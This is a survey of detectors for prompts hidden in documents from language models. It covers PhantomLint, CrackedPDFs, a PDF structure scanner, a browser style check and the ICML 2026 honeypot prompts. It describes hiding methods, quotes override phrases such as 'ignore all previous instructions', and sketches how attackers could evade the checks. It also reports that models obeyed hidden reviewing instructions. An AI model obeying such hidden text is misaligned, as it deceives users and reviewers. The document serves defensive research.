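*PhantomLint*, a tool by Toby Murray, uses OCR to check PDFs and web pages. It reports a passage only if the passage resembles an instruction to a language model and is missing from the displayed page. Murray's own paper shows why the second condition is needed. It quotes many injected prompts in plain view, so a detector that scanned only its text would probably flag it.

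PhantomLint checks a document in six steps:

1. Split the document into small blocks of text, such as one text node of a web page.
2. Compare each block with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, including "give a positive review" and "this candidate is well qualified". A small language model measures similarity of meaning, so the wording need not match exactly.
3. If part of a block looks suspicious, find the smallest area of the page that contains the block and render it as an image.
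4. Run OCR on the image.
5. List the words in the block that the OCR program did not find.
6. Report any passage that is both suspicious and missing from the OCR text.

For a block $b$:

$$\text{reported text} = \text{suspicious}(b) \cap \big(\text{extracted}(b) \setminus \text{OCR}(b)\big)$$

The area being compared has to be small because a visible copy of the same words elsewhere on the page would otherwise count as a match for the hidden text. OCR runs only on suspicious blocks, which saves time and keeps most OCR errors from causing false alarms.

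Before comparing the two views, Murray's PhantomLint enlarges a PDF's page boundaries and switches on its hidden layers, because its extractor would otherwise skip text in those places. It also blurs low-contrast parts of the image before running OCR, because the OCR program, Tesseract, can read text one shade off pure white on a white page, which a person can't see.

The idea comes from web search. Murray cites earlier software for detecting cloaking, the practice of hiding text in web pages to influence search engines. The software compared the page a crawler downloaded with the page in a visitor's browser.

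### What the PhantomLint tests measured

Murray ran the tool on 3,402 documents in all.

| Documents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files with hidden prompts | 26 | 26 |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference | 3,257 | 3, all false alarms |
| Real documents with hidden prompts | 113 | 113 |
| Real documents with visible prompts | 6 | 0 |

The synthetic files covered nine ways of hiding text, including white text, covered text and a font that draws every character as a blank. Three of the 3,257 conference papers were false positives, a rate of 0.092%. OCR failures caused all three, two on non-English characters and one on very small print. With so few errors, the true rate for such papers could be between about 0.02% and 0.27%.

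The perfect score on real documents is weak evidence that PhantomLint can detect hidden prompts with unusual wording. Murray found most of these documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list. PhantomLint also found no hidden prompts in the conference papers, although ICML's organisers had reported some in accepted papers. The authors may have removed them before Murray downloaded the files, or the tool may have missed them.

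Some hidden text would never reach the OCR step because it doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases. Examples are the suffix that turned LARK-27 into LARK-27XQ9 in Liu and Ming's tests and the sixth algebra problem in Howard's quiz. PhantomLint searches for hidden instructions, so it would miss a hidden false claim.

PhantomLint also ignores word order. If an extractor reads a two-column page in the wrong sequence, the tool finds no difference because every word is still on the page. Liu and Ming argue that no comparison can detect a font that displays "ABC" but extracts as "CAB", since the letters are the same. That seems too strong, because although a comparison that only counted letters would miss the change, one that compared whole words would show that "CAB" is not on the page.

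A more basic problem is that PhantomLint extracts text with its own library, PyMuPDF, while the model's ingestion stack may use another. Liu and Ming found that MuPDF, which PyMuPDF is built on, returned misleading text from 19 of their 25 test files. On some of the other six, PhantomLint might find nothing wrong while a different extractor passed misleading text to the model. An operator can avoid this by comparing the page with the text the model will receive.

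### CrackedPDFs and its harmless twins

Thienpreecha and Subramanian built the CrackedPDFs benchmark to test whether a detector can find hidden instructions by reading a PDF's code, without rendering the page. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts, from fourteen templates. They added hidden instructions to copies, using invisible, tiny, white or off-page text and more elaborate methods.

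Each of the 9,774 injected files has a harmless twin made from the same document. Without the twins, a detector might learn to associate a certain layout or template with attacks. Thienpreecha and Subramanian also kept all versions of a document together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector could not score well by memorizing documents.

The test set contained 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones.

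| Detector | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| Hand-written rules | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid | PDF structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |

A detector that flagged every file in this test set would have an F1 of 0.500, because a third of the files were injected. Logistic regression on structure alone was barely better than that. PromptGuard scored even lower because its recall was only 0.252, though its scores imply that about 86% of its flags were correct.

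The model that got the perfect score used only text, and it had learned from giveaways. The generator wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker, and this marker and other stock phrases were among the words the model weighted most heavily. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed such words from the hybrid's text and do not count the perfect score as a real result.

The hybrid was also trained on files from the same generator as the test files, so the table can't show that lost evidence caused PromptGuard's low recall. A fairer test would be to train one model twice on the same cleaned text, once with the structural features and once without.

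Judging by the published figures, nearly all of the hybrid's 78 false alarms came from the harmless twins of the injected files. On a subset containing only the injected files and their twins, the hybrid was 95.9% accurate, which means about 80 errors in 1,946 files. The false-positive rate was therefore about 8% on the twins and close to zero on the other 973 harmless files.

The hybrid scored the injected file higher than its twin in all 973 pairs. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a detector in actual use receives one file at a time and has no twin to compare it with. It has to use a fixed threshold, which is the source of the 80 errors.

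The ranking also failed on acrostics, in which particular letters of a harmless-looking text spell out the message. Thienpreecha and Subramanian held this attack family, among others, out of training. The hybrid ranked the injected file higher in only 42.4% of the acrostic pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. It is unclear how often a language model would detect such a message, or follow it if it did.

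### A scanner for the 25 PDF gaps

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that also works from a PDF's code. It has rules for the features behind each of their 25 gaps, such as replacement text, switched-off layers and fonts without a translation table. It does not look for particular words, so an attacker can't evade it by rephrasing an instruction.

The rules caught all 25 test files, as expected, because Liu and Ming wrote each rule for a known gap. Liu and Ming also tried the scanner on seven samples from another team's attack toolkit. It flagged five and missed the two that used metadata and zero-width characters, which it was not meant to cover.

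Its main advantage is speed. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper on average, while rendering the pages and running OCR took more than 20 seconds. OCR's overhead has long discouraged its use. In 2017, Markwood and colleagues proposed a lightweight alternative because the services they had fooled were avoiding OCR.

Liu and Ming then ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. A high-confidence finding means that a feature directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a confirmed gap, not that the file is malicious.

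| Type of gap | Papers, any finding | Papers, high confidence | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font decoding | 6.81% | 6.81% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Reading order | 3.08% | None | 1.53% | None |
| Hidden text | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.48% | 0.28% |
| Replaced meanings | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.46% | 0.46% |

The 6.81% is about 322 papers. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 and found only harmless fonts, mostly from LaTeX. The sample could have missed a few attacks, but nearly all of these findings were probably false alarms. Findings of replaced meanings and hidden text are much rarer, so they deserve more attention.

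The paper's reviewers objected that the rules are rigid. An operator can't adjust a threshold to trade missed attacks against false alarms, and many flagged files would be safe to give to a model. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to sort incoming files, then running a slower comparison of the displayed page with the extracted text on the files it flags.

Running OCR only on the papers that the scanner flags could save a lot of time. The scanner flagged at most about 10% of the academic papers. For 10,000 similar papers, the scanner would take up to 50 minutes and OCR on the flagged papers about five and a half hours, compared with 56 hours for OCR on everything. OCR could then clear most of the harmless LaTeX fonts, because their extracted words would usually match the page. But it would never examine an attack that the scanner had missed.

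### Filters that remove hidden text

Some ingestion stacks delete suspicious text without flagging the file. Of the PDF extractors that Liu and Ming tested, only OpenDataLoader advertised filters against prompt injection. The filters removed only 3 of the 11 kinds of hidden text and did not stop an altered translation table from producing false letters. OpenDataLoader also extracted the text of the two-column and three-column pages in the wrong order.

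Kimi's service removed many hidden paragraphs but let through short hidden suffixes, so it seems to filter by passage. The filter may have classified each chunk of text as a whole, in which case a few hidden characters inside a visible line would not have triggered it.

A comparison of the extracted text with the displayed page could catch the suffix if it checked every word, not just passages that resemble instructions. It would then also flag every OCR error in a code, name or number.

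### Checking styles in the browser

A browser has already computed how each part of a web page should look, so software can query the browser instead of running OCR. In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) describe a Chrome extension that does this before an agent reads the page. For each piece of text, the extension gets the surrounding element's computed style, which is the result of applying all the page's style rules. It blocks the content if the opacity is below 0.1 or the font size is close to zero. The design also covers text positioned outside the visible window, but the prototype concentrates on opacity and font size.

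The check took about 0.06 milliseconds on average, compared with 288 milliseconds for a language model in the cloud, but it missed most of the samples that hid text with CSS. Lan and Kaul generated 1,000 samples, of which 240 used this method. The check blocked 89 samples in total, so it missed at least 151 of the 240, or 63%. Some of these attacks put text behind other layers of the page, which the prototype's rules don't cover.

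CSS opacity may cause other misses. If a box is fully transparent, the paragraphs inside it are invisible too, but each paragraph's own computed opacity is still 1. A check that looks only at the element directly around the text would treat the text as visible.

The prototype would probably have a similar limit on real pages. Khodayari and colleagues classed 2,703 instructions as hidden, including 1,358 in tiny text and 20 in transparent text. The prototype's two rules would have caught at most 1,378 of them, or 51%. Neither rule covers low contrast, the most common method. Lan and Kaul say their extension could calculate contrast too, but it would need a threshold that didn't block legible grey text.

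The complete system let through only 0.88% of attacks, mostly because of its other two layers, the cloud model and a set of fixed rules that limit what kinds of requests an agent can send and where it can send them. The fixed rules also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks. That figure reflects the limits on the agent's actions and doesn't measure how often the style check raises false alarms.

### False alarms among 10,000 files

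The value of a warning depends on how many files contain attacks. If $p$ is the share of files with an injection, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a company receives 10,000 files, of which 100 (1%) contain an injection and 9,900 are harmless. The table uses three of the published rates and generously assumes that each tool catches all 100 attacks.

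| Source of the false-positive rate | Rate | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint on conference papers | 0.092% | 9 | 92% |
| CrackedPDFs hybrid (78 of 1,946) | 4.0% | 397 | 20% |
| Liu and Ming's font rules on academic papers | 6.81% | 674 | 13% |

A person could check every flagged file if there were only 9 false alarms, but with 397 the company would need another automatic check or have to ignore most warnings.

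These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the rates come from different collections of files. PhantomLint's rate comes from finished conference papers, which rarely contain anything like its ten phrases. Résumés might produce more false alarms, since they often include statements like "this candidate is well qualified". The CrackedPDFs rate comes from synthetic one-page files and depends heavily on the mix of harmless files. The hybrid would raise about 794 false alarms if all 9,900 harmless files resembled the twins, but almost none if they resembled the other harmless files.

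A 1% share of attacks is also high for many uses. In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found an injection in one of every 124,000 pages they searched. At that frequency, a 0.092% false-positive rate would produce about 114 false alarms for each real injection, and a 4% rate would produce nearly 5,000. Their keyword search missed some injections, and PDFs may differ from web pages. But a tool that works well on files that strangers send to a hiring department could be useless for screening the open web.

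### Hidden text with an honest purpose

Correctly detecting hidden text doesn't show that anyone meant harm. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) calls invisible content in PDFs "omnipresent" and gives metadata, accessibility features and scanned documents with OCR text as examples.

For scanned documents, comparing the displayed page with the extracted text has an advantage over structural rules. A rule against invisible text would flag the searchable text layer behind a scanned contract. A comparison would find little difference, because OCR of the page image should return roughly the same words as that layer.

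Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text can't distinguish honest hidden text from an attack when the honest text is itself an instruction. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers of ICML 2026 put a hidden instruction in every submitted paper. The instruction was for any language model reading the PDF to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The phrases helped to identify 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

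A comparison tool should flag every one of those PDFs because each contains a hidden instruction, but an operator who then blamed the paper's authors would be wrong. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers of NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, used the same method. The reviewer Sören Auer made this mistake without a comparison tool. He found a hidden prompt after converting a paper to Word and at first rejected the paper, thinking that its authors had planted the prompt. He withdrew the objection after finding prompts in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit.

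ICML (2026) runs injection detectors on submissions and forbids authors to plant prompts, but it does not penalise prompts that are meant only to detect AI-written reviews. To apply that rule, someone has to read the hidden text and judge its purpose. An operator protecting a reviewer's assistant might reasonably block all such prompts, penalised or not, since none of them came from the user.

### Attackers who know how the check works

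None of the PDF results above covers attackers who study the tool and change their attacks to avoid it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian state that their claims exclude such attackers. Murray tested many hiding methods, but with simple, typical prompts.

An attacker who knew how PhantomLint works could evade it by making a passage fail either of its two conditions. A passage whose wording is far from the ten phrases would not reach the OCR step. Text faint enough for a busy person to overlook but clear enough for OCR would count as visible, and the tool would report no difference. Stronger blurring might catch more faint text, but it would also make OCR fail more often on small print, a failure that already caused one of the three false alarms. The design lets an operator improve the first step by replacing the phrase list with a better detector.

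Lan and Kaul tested their browser extension against attackers who knew its design. The attackers split an instruction into single characters across many page elements, wrapped it in polite business language, or tried to send data out through approved sites. The style check caught none of the 300 attacks, but the other layers stopped all but 2.

Those attacks avoided the style check mainly because they did not depend on text it would flag as hidden. They do not show how well the check would work against an attacker who kept the text invisible and searched for a style its rules do not cover. A stronger test would let the attacker see the result of each attempt and try again. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier this way, and the attacker eventually succeeded on most tasks.
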